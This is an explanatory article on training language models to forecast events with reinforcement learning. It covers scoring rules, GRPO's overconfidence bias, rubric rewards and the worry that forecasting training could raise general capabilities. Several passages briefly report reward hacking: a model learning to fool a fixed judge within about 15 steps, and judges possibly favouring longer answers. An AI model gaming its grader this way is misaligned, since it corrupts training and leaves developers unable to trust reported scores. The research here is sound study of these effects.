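# Training language models to forecast events, and whether it makes them more capable in general

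## What is forecasting training, and what is the worry about it?

Forecasting training teaches a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to predict events. Researchers ask the model about elections, wars, court cases or product launches. The outcomes are on public record, but the model has never been shown them. A program compares each forecast with what happened and adjusts the model to make forecasts like the better ones more likely. The people who work on this mainly want to improve public and institutional judgment. Some of them also expect the training to make models more capable in general, which would help with work such as policy advice but could also make models better at planning cyberattacks.

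### A question about Ukraine

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic pipeline that turns daily news into forecasting questions. Its worked example uses a live blog in *The Guardian* that covered the Ukrainian parliament's vote on a new prime minister on 17 July 2025. A language model turned that coverage into a question: whom will parliament confirm as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025?

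A forecasting question needs a stated date and a stated way of deciding the answer. This one has a line of background (parliament is about to vote), a deadline, a source of truth (the official announcement from the Verkhovna Rada, the parliament) and an answer format (the person's full name). These details make it possible to resolve the question. Its "resolution" is both the moment the answer becomes known and the answer itself, here Yulia Svyrydenko. "Will Ukraine have a stronger government next year?" could never be resolved this way, because two honest judges could disagree about the answer.

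The pipeline writes each question after the event has happened. This works because a language model's training text ends at a certain date, called its knowledge cutoff. Chandak and colleagues trained a small version of Qwen3, a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2025, so for that model a vote in July 2025 is still in the future. Testing a model on past events that happened after its cutoff is called backtesting, and it means researchers don't have to wait for new events. The constant risk is leakage, where information about the outcome reaches the model before it forecasts. For example, a news page updated after the vote could reveal the result. Chandak and colleagues therefore supply only articles dated at least a month before the question resolves, from an archive that does not change.

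The training questions stop in April 2025, so the Ukrainian question illustrates the method but was not used in training. The roughly 52,000 training questions went through the same steps. The model receives a question with up to five excerpts from earlier news, writes out some reasoning, and ends with an answer and a probability. A second model checks whether the answer matches the recorded one, and a formula computes a score from that result and the probability. The training program collects eight such attempts at each question, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the text of the above-average attempts more probable. This is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts rather than by copying worked solutions. That is very useful for forecasting, because detailed and correct reasoning about future events is hard to find.

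The score here is a verifiable reward, meaning that a program computes it by checking an answer against a fixed fact or test, with no human rating. Such rewards had already produced large gains in mathematics, where the program compares a number with the known solution, and in coding, where it runs tests on the code. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points out that forecasting differs because the outcomes arrive late and are noisy. A correct answer to a math problem always earns full marks, but events that a forecaster rightly gives a 70% chance still fail to happen three times in ten, and a poor forecaster will sometimes outscore an expert by luck.

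The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25. Suppose a forecaster had given a 70% chance that parliament would confirm Svyrydenko by 17 July. It did, so the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Had it not, the score would have been 0.49. Over many questions, one can also measure calibration, or how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Events given 70% should happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone is a weak test, because a forecaster who gave every question the historical share of "yes" answers would be well calibrated but almost useless. The Brier score would reveal this weakness.

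### Why people want AI forecasters

A statistical model would not have helped much with the Ukrainian vote, because there is no long series of comparable votes to fit it to. Questions like this call for judgmental forecasting, which uses research and reasoning when data are too scarce for a statistical model. Governments constantly rely on such forecasts. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao et al., 2022) gives the example of forecasts of the spread of COVID-19, which led to lockdowns and border closures in 2020. But there are few good human forecasters, so most questions never get a careful forecast. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang et al., 2024) adds that human forecasts are expensive, often late, and seldom come with reasons that a decision-maker could examine.

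Some writers think the decisions that matter most are about AI itself. Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), attributes most of the risk of an AI takeover to mistakes that well-informed people would not make. He would more than halve his estimate of that risk if he expected people to hold well-calibrated beliefs about it. *The near term potential of AI forecasting*, an essay by a member of the forecasting company FutureSearch, argues for forecasts as a public good. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, already produce accurate probabilities, but mostly on questions of little public value, and bettors have no reason to explain their bets. AI labour is cheap, and its users can direct it at the questions that matter.

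### From tournament questions to reinforcement learning

Zou and colleagues made the first serious attempt to measure how well language models forecast compared with people. They collected 6,707 questions from three public forecasting tournaments and paired them with a news archive sorted by date, so that a model could read only what a human forecaster could have read at the time. On yes/no questions, their best model was right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and 92% for the pooled forecast of the human participants. The same underlying model came close to human performance on other language tests, so its low score reflected difficulty with forecasting rather than with reading.

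Two years later, Halawi and colleagues tested 14 newer models without access to news, and most did about as well as chance or worse. The best, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, had a Brier score of 0.208. They then built a system that searched for articles, summarised them, reasoned over them and averaged several forecasts. For part of this system, they generated many forecasts for old questions, kept those that had beaten the human crowd, and used them to fine-tune a model (train it further). The whole system scored 0.179, compared with the crowd's 0.149. Averaging the system's forecasts with the crowd's gave 0.146, slightly better than either alone, which is perhaps the more useful result for anyone who wants to advise an institution.

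Other reports from 2024 claimed that models matched superforecasters, the top tier of human forecasters, but their evaluations turned out to be flawed. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that some used too few questions, some asked about events from before the model's knowledge cutoff, and some let the model find articles published after the event.

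In 2025, researchers began training models on the outcomes of events. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Benjamin Turtel, Danny Franklin and Philipp Schoenegger had a model produce competing forecasts for questions from the prediction market Polymarket, ranked the forecasts by how close they came to the truth, and trained the model to prefer the closer ones. A few months later, Turtel and colleagues used reinforcement learning, with the Brier score itself as the reward. They showed the model each question only once, in date order, because a second pass taught it the outcomes themselves. The model had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It scored 0.190 on held-out Polymarket questions (lower is better), compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1 and 0.151 for the market's own prices.

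Since then, researchers have mostly worked on scaling up training and giving models access to information. Chandak and colleagues replaced market questions with generated ones. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, let models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters consult news summaries or old versions of Wikipedia pages. *FutureWorld* (2026) generates about 2,000 questions a day about future events, stores the model's forecasts, and assigns rewards as the answers become known, so it involves no backtesting.

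### The worry in four premises

The worry is that successfully training language models to forecast events would also make them more capable in general. The argument for this has four premises.

1. Resolved questions can supply reward at scale.
2. Training on them improves a model's general grasp of the world, and not only its scores on news questions.
3. That grasp carries over to choosing actions.
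4. The gain is large beside what other training gives, and it reaches dangerous capabilities: abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as automating AI research, cyberattack or long-range strategic planning by an AI.

The argument needs all four, and each can fail while the others hold. The sections below test them in turn.

There is always more news, which supports the first premise. But Lee and colleagues describe how the supply of usable past events shrinks as models improve. Events from before a model's knowledge cutoff are of little use for training it, because it can recall the answer without searching or reasoning, and each newer model has a later cutoff.

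Two examples from Chandak and colleagues show how the second premise could prove true or false. One question asked which country would face a new 25% US tariff by the end of July 2025. Before training, the model answered South Korea with 85% confidence. Late in training, it answered China with about 30% confidence. The correct answer was India. The penalty for the wrong answer fell from 0.72 to 0.09 because the model had learned to hedge, and nothing in its reply suggests a better understanding of trade policy. Another question asked who would give Harvard one week to hand over records on its exchange visitors. Before training, the model named the Secretary of Homeland Security, who appeared in the articles. After training, it used a hint in the background text that such orders come from the Secretary of State and named the right person. Both changes raise the score, but only the second looks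 like an improvement that might carry over to other tasks. These are single examples, so they don't show how common each kind of change is.

The third premise could fail because forecasting involves predicting events, not influencing them. A model might become very good at judging whether a parliament will confirm a nominee but no better at getting one confirmed. To do that, it has to compare what would follow from different moves, including moves that nobody has ever made. The fourth premise could fail because a real gain might still be small next to what developers already get from training on mathematics and code, or might be limited to harmless abilities such as knowing when to answer "I don't know".

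No published work seems to combine these four premises in an argument about forecasting. The first three appear in print, but mostly as hopes. Levy's essay *We should be scaling RL on forecasting* comes closest to stating them as a chain. He considers reinforcement learning on mathematics and code too narrow, and proposes forecasting as a general replacement that rewards what is true. He expects this to produce a better "long term world model", which would in turn improve planning and advice. He disagrees with the last step of the worry, because he thinks a system that only answers questions with probabilities is safer than one that acts.

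Others make smaller claims, but none presents them as measured results. Chandak and colleagues write that training forecasters at scale "may lead to emergent improvements" in reasoning about uncertainty, seeking information and updating beliefs. Lee and colleagues list general AI agents and AI scientists among the possible uses for a forecaster's probabilistic reasoning. The organisers of *Forecasting as a New Frontier of Intelligence*, a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, describe forecasting as a core capability of general-purpose AI.

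Less has been written in favor of caution. Finnveden remarks in passing, in an essay for Forethought, that an AI trained to predict the stock market could develop powerful methods and hypotheses about the world while its developers saw only projected prices. This is roughly the second premise, with the added problem that developers would not see what the AI had learned. Yet the same essay recommends generating forecasting questions automatically, partly for use as training data. Finnveden declines to recommend a different technique, pretraining models on synthetic text, because he thinks it "would be very useful for AI capabilities". He evidently did not have the same concern about forecasting questions, but he was writing in August 2024, before anyone had published results from reinforcement learning on them.

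## How does a resolved question become a reward?

The first premise of the worry is that resolved questions can supply reward at scale. A resolved question supplies only a fact, such as that a central bank did not cut its interest rate. A program has to use that fact to score each forecast, then use the scores to update the model. Some plausible ways of doing this teach the model to exaggerate its confidence, and others to stop guessing.

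### One training step

Suppose the question is whether a central bank will cut its interest rate at next month's meeting. The training program first combines the question, the rules for resolving it, and evidence from before the forecast date into the model's input. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, the forecasting company Mantic describes having research agents gather the evidence beforehand and storing the result as a fixed prompt. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the model do its own research during training. The model can search a news archive that returns nothing dated after the forecast, read articles, and run short programs.

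The model then answers the same question several times. The program picks each word with some randomness, so the attempts differ in their reasoning and final probability. Turtel and colleagues used four attempts per question, Mantic eight, and Ye and colleagues sixteen. Suppose four attempts give probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%, and the bank leaves its rate unchanged. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, which average 0.125. An attempt's "advantage" is how far its error is below that average, so the advantages are +0.115, +0.085, +0.035 and −0.235.

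Finally, the program adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of the first three attempts more probable and the text of the fourth less probable, in proportion to their advantages. This applies to everything the model wrote, including its reasoning and search queries, but not to the articles it read. To keep training stable, the program limits how strongly one update can push the probability of any word. Chandak and colleagues made about 1,300 updates to train their final model.

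In this example, training reinforced the 10% forecast most. If the true chance of a cut was 30%, it should have reinforced the 30% forecast most. If the bank had cut its rate, the advantages would have been −0.285, −0.115, +0.035 and +0.365. Weighting the advantages by the 70% chance of no cut and the 30% chance of a cut gives averages of −0.005, +0.025, +0.035 and −0.055, so the 30% forecast does best on average. A single question will often push the model the wrong way, and the method relies on these errors cancelling out over thousands of questions.

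### Why the Brier score favours the true probability

A proper scoring rule is a score for probabilities whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true belief. The Brier score has this property, and the proof takes one line. If the true chance is p and the forecaster reports r, the expected loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The first term on the right is the uncertainty of the event, which does not depend on r. The second is zero only when r equals p. The table below gives values for a true chance of 0.3. Its last column shows the expected loss under the log score, another common rule.

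| Report | Brier loss if it happens | Brier loss if it doesn't | Expected Brier loss | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 | infinite |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Other scores that look just as sensible fail this test. Suppose the loss were the absolute difference between the report and the outcome, instead of the squared difference. If a model estimated an event's probability at 0.3, reporting 0.3 would give an average loss of 0.42, while reporting 0 would give only 0.30. A model trained on this loss would learn to report 0 for every event whose probability it estimated at below 0.5.

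The "true chance" here means the chance given what the forecaster has read. It can be 30% a month before the meeting and 80% the day before, and both forecasts can be scored fairly against the same outcome. Ye and colleagues use this to get more training from each event by having the model forecast it at several dates, which turns 1,028 events into 3,965 tasks. They also prove that a forecaster's expected shortfall splits into an "information gap", from evidence in the archive that the model didn't find, and a "reporting gap", from stating the wrong probability for the evidence it did find. A proper score penalises both, so in principle it trains the model to research as well as to judge evidence.

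Ye and colleagues measured the two parts separately by giving the articles one model had found to other models. Better use of the same articles improved the Brier score several times as much as better articles did. This matters for the second premise of the worry, because a smaller reporting gap could come from deeper reasoning about the evidence or just from better habits in stating confidence. The trained model kept a sizeable part of its lead over the untrained one even when neither saw any articles, which suggests that some of the lead comes from those habits or from better use of background knowledge.

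### The log score and rare events

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is also proper, as the last column of the table illustrates, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the Brier loss is 0.98 and the log loss is 4.6. If the forecast was 0.1%, the Brier loss rises only to 0.998, while the log loss rises to 6.9. The log loss is infinite if the forecast was zero.

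Mantic tried both the Brier score and the log score as training rewards for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, and found training more stable with the Brier score. The Thinking Machines post suggests this may be because the Brier score stays between 0 and 1, so the updates vary less from one sample of attempts to the next. Under the log score, one confident mistake can outweigh many ordinary forecasts. Mantic still uses a log score to grade the finished model.

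Developers can make the log score finite by putting a floor under the probability. Ye and colleagues use a floor of 0.001 in their experiments with log rewards, and show that the score is then no longer proper. For example, if an event with a true chance of 1 in 2,000 happens, an honest forecast and a forecast of zero are both scored as if they were 0.001. If it doesn't happen, the forecast of zero scores slightly better, so the model gets the best expected score by forecasting zero.

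The Brier score does rank the honest forecast first here, but only by a quarter of a millionth of a point, which random variation in training would easily outweigh. The difference between zero and 1 in 2,000 can matter a great deal to an institution that cares about rare disasters, but training with either reward is a poor way to get a model to distinguish them.

### How GRPO can reward overconfidence

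The usual algorithm for these updates is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for training on mathematics. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict how well the model will score, and compares each attempt with that prediction. GRPO saves this expense by comparing the attempts at a question with one another. Its full formula has one more step than the example above:

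advantage of attempt i = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε)

Here r stands for the rewards of all the attempts at one question, std for their standard deviation, and ε for a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The division puts all questions on the same scale, so those with widely scattered rewards don't dominate training. In mathematics, where the right answer is fixed, this mainly changes how much weight each problem gets, but with uncertain events it can change which forecast training favors.

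Suppose the true chance is 0.3, and half of the attempts report 0.1 while the other half report 0.3. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.81 and −0.49, with a standard deviation of 0.16. If it doesn't, they are −0.01 and −0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the attempts that report 0.3 gain 0.16 in the first case and lose 0.04 in the second. Their average advantage is 0.3 × 0.16 − 0.7 × 0.04 = +0.02, so training moves the model towards 0.3. With the division, they gain 1 in the first case and lose 1 in the second, for an average of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so training moves the model away from the correct forecast. The lower forecast earns the higher reward 70% of the time. It falls short by four times as much in the other 30%, but the division makes the two gaps equal.

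Bereket and Leskovec (2025) worked this out for yes/no outcomes in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, and Ye and colleagues extend the result to any number of outcomes in their Proposition 2. If q(k) is the true chance of outcome k, and σ(k) is the standard deviation of the rewards when k happens, GRPO trains the model towards q(k)/σ(k), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The tiny ε makes no practical difference here. In the example, "yes" gets 0.3/0.16 = 1.875 and "no" gets 0.7/0.04 = 17.5, so the target for "yes" is 1.875/19.375, or about 0.10 instead of 0.30. The target changes as the model's forecasts move towards it, and is about 0.03 once the attempts are split between 0.05 and 0.10.

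Bereket and Leskovec first saw the effect in a toy experiment with 10,000 made-up questions in 20 categories, each with its own hidden rate of "yes" answers. They trained a minimal model that could only choose a probability between 1% and 99%. Standard GRPO drove it to 1% for every category with a rate below one half and to 99% for every category with a rate above one half. The average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was 0.24, compared with 0.002 when they left out the division. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to predict whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a cell. The gap was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. In both experiments the share of correct yes/no calls hardly changed, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

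Those experiments used the log score. Bereket and Leskovec calculated that the Brier score should produce the same bias, but did not train a model to check. Ye and colleagues did, training GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, on real forecasting questions with each score, with and without the division. With both scores, the division made the probabilities worse and too extreme, while the model picked the right outcome about as often as before.

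Turtel and colleagues had already seen this problem in May 2025. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. For example, it gave a probability of 0 to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times during a press appearance with Emmanuel Macron. Without the division, the share of extreme forecasts was 7.9%. Extreme probabilities are right for some events, so these shares don't measure error directly, but a forecast of exactly 0 for something merely unlikely is a mistake.

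The fix is to subtract the mean and leave out the division. Ye and colleagues prove that this keeps the direction of the update correct on average and shrinks it only slightly, to 7/8 of its size with eight attempts. Mantic, Chandak and colleagues, and Turtel and colleagues use this method or a close variant.

Proposition 2 describes only the pull on a forecast at one moment, for fixed evidence and a very large group of attempts, and it ignores penalties for badly formatted answers. In practice, attempts at the same question may have found different articles, and the target shifts after every update, so the result doesn't determine where training ends up. With three or more possible outcomes, the division can cause overconfidence, but it can also flatten a forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another. Removing the division eliminates only one source of error, so it doesn't guarantee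 good calibration.

### Scoring answers in words

A question such as "Who will be Ukraine's next prime minister?" has no fixed list of possible answers. Chandak and colleagues ask the model for its single best answer and a probability q that this answer is right. They start from the version of the Brier score for several outcomes, which adds up the squared errors over all possible answers, and count every answer that the model didn't name as having probability zero. They acknowledge that this is not strictly correct, since a forecaster may have a second and third candidate in mind. After they add a constant, the score is

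- 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right
- −q² if the answer is wrong

A right answer at 80% confidence earns 0.96, and a wrong one earns −0.64. Any answer at 0% confidence earns 0. If the model states confidence q in an answer that has a true chance p of being right, its expected score is 2pq − q². This is highest when q equals p, where it equals p². The model therefore scores best on average by naming the most likely answer and stating its true chance of being right.

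The p² causes a problem on hard questions. An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 on average, even with perfect calibration, so the model gains almost nothing by guessing. If it doesn't guess, training can't reinforce the guesses that would have been good. When Chandak and colleagues trained on this score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time.

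They therefore added a bonus of 1 for a right answer. The same 10% guess now earns 0.11 on average, eleven times as much. The bonus doesn't depend on q, so the best probability to state is still the true one. With this reward, "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. On 207 validation questions drawn from *The Guardian*, the combined reward gave higher accuracy than rewarding the Brier score alone, and an equally good Brier score. Rewarding accuracy alone didn't train the model to state its confidence accurately, and its Brier score was below zero, worse than if it had given every answer a probability of 0.

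The Brier-only and combined rewards are more similar than their names suggest. Chandak and colleagues note that their Brier-only reward is the same as one Mehul Damani and colleagues had proposed for general question answering. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes that method as adding a Brier-score reward for calibration to the usual reward for a correct answer. So the Brier-only reward already includes one point for a correct answer, and the combined reward includes two. The experiment shows that the weight on correctness matters, but not that two is the best weight.

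*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, an ICML 2026 paper, argues that raising accuracy and reducing calibration error require conflicting changes to a model's parameters, and proposes training the two separately. Such a conflict would not change the best possible forecast in the calculation above, but it could make that forecast harder to learn when one reward covers both goals.

A second model has to judge these answers because a correct answer can be worded in different ways, such as "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton". For the final evaluation, Chandak and colleagues switch to a different judge, in case the forecaster has learned to exploit the quirks of the first. The two judges agree on about 97% of answers, and manual checks found at least 95% of the verdicts to be correct. The reward is still verifiable, since there is a recorded fact to check against, but the judge occasionally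 makes mistakes.

### What the outcome leaves unchecked

All of these rewards depend only on the final answer and its probability. Training therefore reinforces or discourages the model's reasoning along with its answer, regardless of how good the reasoning was. Bereket and Leskovec caution that even their well-calibrated models did not necessarily reason rigorously about uncertainty. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes how training could make reasoning worse, since rewarding a match with one known outcome may favour arguments that explain that outcome over arguments that the evidence supported at the time.

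Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) report this kind of damage in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to estimate a team's chance of winning during American football games. Rewarding each forecast according to the outcome of a single game failed, partly because the updates corrupted the written reasoning. They then replaced each outcome with the share of past teams in a similar position that had gone on to win, and kept the updates from affecting the reasoning. The model's direct predictions became as well calibrated as the betting market. This remedy is of little use for questions that call for judgmental forecasting, because they don't have the many similar past cases that football does.

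After Turtel and colleagues removed the division from GRPO, their model sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an answer or wrote gibberish. They added penalties for foreign-language passages, nonsense and missing explanations, and a possible bonus for a good explanation. These failures became less common but did not disappear.

Xu et al. also warn that outcome rewards may, in some set-ups, teach a model to fall back on base rates (how often similar events have happened). *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) tested a related objection, that scoring claims against settled facts encourages vagueness. Over twelve rounds, a model made probabilistic claims about how computer programs would perform and learned from the results. Its calibration error fell by 40%, and its ability to tell likely claims from unlikely ones doubled. This kind of reward therefore doesn't have to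 produce vague forecasts, at least where thousands of claims can be settled quickly, but forecasters of world events get far fewer results and wait much longer for them.

### Rewarding the reasoning directly

Another approach is to have a judge grade the reasoning and ignore the outcome. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) developed such a system in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*. They argue that outcomes arrive too slowly and don't show whether a correct forecast came from sound reasoning or luck. As evidence, they checked 150 attempts at 30 live questions for errors such as overstated evidence and unsupported changes of probability. Attempts with errors predicted the right outcome about as often as attempts without them. This could mean that outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of reasoning, as they argue, or that these errors don't affect forecasts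 much. Thirty questions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Their model works in segments. It searches for a while, then writes a structured summary with its current probabilities, the evidence so far and what to look up next. The program clears everything else from the model's working text, and the next segment starts from the summary. A second language model, GLM-5.2, grades each segment against a rubric without seeing the outcome. The rubric has five headings: search, evidence, inference, probability and history (whether the summary is faithful to what the model found). Each heading has three criteria, each worth 0 to 2 points, and the reward is the average score, rescaled to 0–1. A serious violation, such as an invented fact, sets the reward to −1.

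With this method, training doesn't have to wait for events to happen. Chai and colleagues used 680 questions that resolved only after training. Each segment also gets its own grade, so a well-chosen search can earn reward even if the model later draws the wrong conclusion. The flaw in GRPO doesn't arise in the same form, because the rewards don't depend on which outcome happens.

Rubric training did improve the final forecasts when Chai and colleagues scored them against real outcomes. They first fine-tuned a model with 35 billion parameters on examples of the segment format, then trained it on the rubric. On 229 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, rubric training lowered the Brier score from 0.192 to 0.151 with PPO and to 0.176 with GRPO. Without the segments, when the judge gave one grade to the whole attempt, PPO left the score almost unchanged, at 0.197 compared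 with 0.198 for the untrained model, while GRPO lowered it to 0.179. The segment format therefore seems important to the gain with PPO, though the runs without segments also skipped the fine-tuning. The experiments show that rubric rewards can work, but they don't include the same model trained on outcomes, so they don't show whether rubric rewards work better than outcome rewards.

Chai and colleagues also prove that grading segments can make training less noisy without changing its average direction. The proof assumes an ideal rubric, which grades each segment by how much it changes the expected final reward. To give such grades, a judge would need to know how much every search and inference improved the forecast, which is itself a hard forecasting problem. They show that an imperfect rubric still helps if its errors are small enough, but this doesn't establish that their own rubric is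 accurate enough.

The model may learn to get high scores from the judge instead of forecasting well. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* measured how fast this can happen with a judge that was trained to recognise good answers and then kept fixed. A system that searched for answers the judge would rate highly found a way to fool it within about 15 steps, and its true score stalled at 0.178, compared with 0.869 under a checker that could not be fooled. Chai and colleagues trained for only about 136 updates, and their models' better Brier scores suggest that they avoided a failure this severe. However, the models wrote 14% to 24% more text after rubric training. Chai and colleagues interpret this as more thorough reasoning, but a judge that favours longer answers could also have caused it.

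One remedy is to keep correcting the judge with real outcomes. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, this raised the true score to 0.297, and the score was still rising when the experiment ended. Correcting the judge this way brings back the wait for outcomes that Chai and colleagues wanted to avoid, though perhaps for only a small share of questions. Outcomes for 150 answers that the judge had picked improved it more than outcomes for 1,500 answers chosen at random.

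## What does forecasting add to training on mathematics, code and text?

The main reason to train on resolved events is that they cover far more of the world than mathematics and code do. However, they give slower and noisier rewards. Whether the broader coverage makes up for the noise depends partly on how much models can already learn by predicting text.

### Why events could be a general reward

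In *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster* (2026), Levy bases his case for forecasting on how developers have trained models so far. In pretraining, a model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. The text covers every subject people write about, but imitating it takes the model only to roughly human level. Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts can take it further. DeepSeek demonstrated this with its R1 model in January 2025 on short, self-contained problems in mathematics and code, but Levy thinks that step gave up the generality of pretraining. He grants that a superhuman coder might change everything by speeding up AI research. Otherwise he expects it to bring mostly more software, whereas he thinks a superhuman forecaster would help with any decision that depends on what happens next.

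*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward based on news published after the forecast date. A second language model, which stays fixed during training, reads this news and records what happened. Many attempts to reward open-ended work use a judge that has the same information as the model it judges, so the judge's mistakes can enter the reward. Here the second model has information that the forecaster could not have had. It can still misread an article, but it never sees the forecasts, so the forecaster cannot learn to write answers that sway it. The 5,120 training questions cover politics, economics and company news, and nobody had to rate an answer.

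Lee and colleagues would go much further, drawing questions from economic statistics, weather records, conflict databases and research papers as well as news. They also hope to cover questions that no outcome settles directly, such as which charity would do the most good with a donation, by breaking them into measurable parts. They cite an experiment in which Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained a model on 7,000 pairs of AI research ideas to predict which idea in each pair would do better on benchmarks. On 1,500 later pairs, the model was right 77% of the time, while agents without this training did no better than chance.

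In their discussion of broader impacts, Lee and colleagues propose two ways to put such skills into general AI systems. Developers could mix forecasting into a model's general training, so that estimating probabilities becomes part of how it reasons about everything else. Or they could keep the forecaster separate and let other AI agents consult it. An agent advising on a new technology could then estimate how competitors and regulators would respond, and an AI scientist could estimate whether an experiment will succeed before spending money on it. Their list of risks includes self-fulfilling forecasts, manipulation of the model's sources, misplaced trust and bias. They treat more capable agents as a benefit and do not list the worry examined here.

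Even when the questions cover many subjects, outcome rewards leave the reasoning unchecked. Lee and colleagues point out that hard mathematics problems are nearly impossible to solve without sound intermediate steps, but a forecaster can push a yes/no answer towards 0% or 100% for no good reason and often be rewarded for it. They suggest grading the reasoning and also asking related questions that a lucky guesser would be unlikely to answer consistently.

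Training on mathematics and code has also advanced a great deal since R1. In his Oxford thesis, dated October 2025, Levy wrote that AI companies had already matched the best human experts in both fields, though he doubted that this would lead to general intelligence. By late 2026, AI systems were proving conjectures that had been open for decades and writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Those companies keep their training methods private, so outsiders can't tell how much of this progress came from reinforcement learning on checkable problems. The progress also doesn't show that such training improves judgment about elections or lawsuits. But it makes the fourth premise of the worry harder to satisfy, because any gain from forecasting has to be large by comparison.

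### How little one outcome reveals

Levy's thesis places forecasting in a "gray zone of verifiability". A program can't check a forecast when the model makes it, but the event eventually settles the question. Even then, the outcome doesn't show what the right forecast was, as with the central bank's rate decision.

Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.7. A forecaster who says 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not it happens. One who says 0.7 gets 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, which averages 0.21. The better forecaster leads by only 0.04 per question on average, but on any single question is either ahead by 0.16 or behind by 0.24. The standard deviation of this lead is about 0.18.

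Over n such questions, the average lead has a standard error of 0.18/√n. A common rule of thumb is to treat a difference as real once it reaches two standard errors. Here that takes (2 × 0.183 / 0.04)², or about 84 questions. More generally, if the worse forecaster is off by d from a true chance of p, the number needed is

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

Halving the error quadruples the number of questions, so the noise becomes more of a problem as the forecaster improves.

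| Forecast compared with 0.7 | Average lead of 0.7 | Standard deviation per question | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 84 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 336 |
| 0.65 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 1,344 |

These numbers are valid only if the outcomes are independent. Lee and colleagues note that many economic indicators rise and fall together, so 84 questions about a single recession would contain much less information than 84 unrelated ones.

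A developer also needs many mathematics problems to measure how good a model is overall, but the reward for each attempt is correct and available at once. In this forecasting case, the reward favours the worse forecast 30% of the time. Sampling more attempts at the same question doesn't average out the luck, because the program scores them all against the same outcome, so the developer needs more events.

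### Averaging, and what it costs

Levy answers that pretraining has the same problem and works anyway. A model can predict the next word very well and still be penalized because the author made a typo. Levy calls this "a solved problem" because developers make large adjustments early in training and progressively smaller ones later, so that random errors cancel out.

He is right that noise doesn't make learning impossible. Turtel and colleagues used 5,120 questions to roughly halve their model's calibration error on questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. But pretraining can average out noise because it has trillions of tokens, and each one moves the model directly towards the word that came next. Chandak and colleagues had about 52,000 events, each with a single outcome for judging several long pieces of reasoning. With smaller adjustments, the model also needs more events to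 learn the same thing.

Levy's thesis directly tests how much noisy outcomes harm training. He took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and trained three versions of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. He rewarded the first for getting close to the true answer. For the second, he treated the answer as the percentage chance of an event and replaced it with 100 or 0 by a weighted coin flip, so an answer of 70 had a 70% chance of becoming 100. He rewarded the third only for using the correct format. After 512 problems, the first version gave the true answer about 75% of the time and the third about 67.5%. The second averaged 65% over several runs, so at this scale the noisy reward was slightly worse than a reward with no information about the answers.

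That result probably overstates the damage from noise. Levy used standard GRPO, which includes the division that causes overconfidence, and he writes in a note added in October 2026 that this weakens his outcome-based results. The division would tend to push an answer of 70 towards 100, and averaging doesn't remove that bias. Still, he estimated that learning from true probabilities is orders of magnitude faster than learning from outcomes.

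True probabilities are rarely available for real events, so Levy's thesis used Polymarket prices instead. A price of 68 cents gives the model a target of 0.68 instead of 0 or 1. This made the reward less noisy and training easier, but his later essay reports that models trained on the prices of popular markets did poorly on other kinds of question. He suspects that they learned to find a good forecast that someone had already published. Training on prices had apparently reduced the generality that was the reason for using events. Levy went back to real outcomes once he had built an archive that the model could search.

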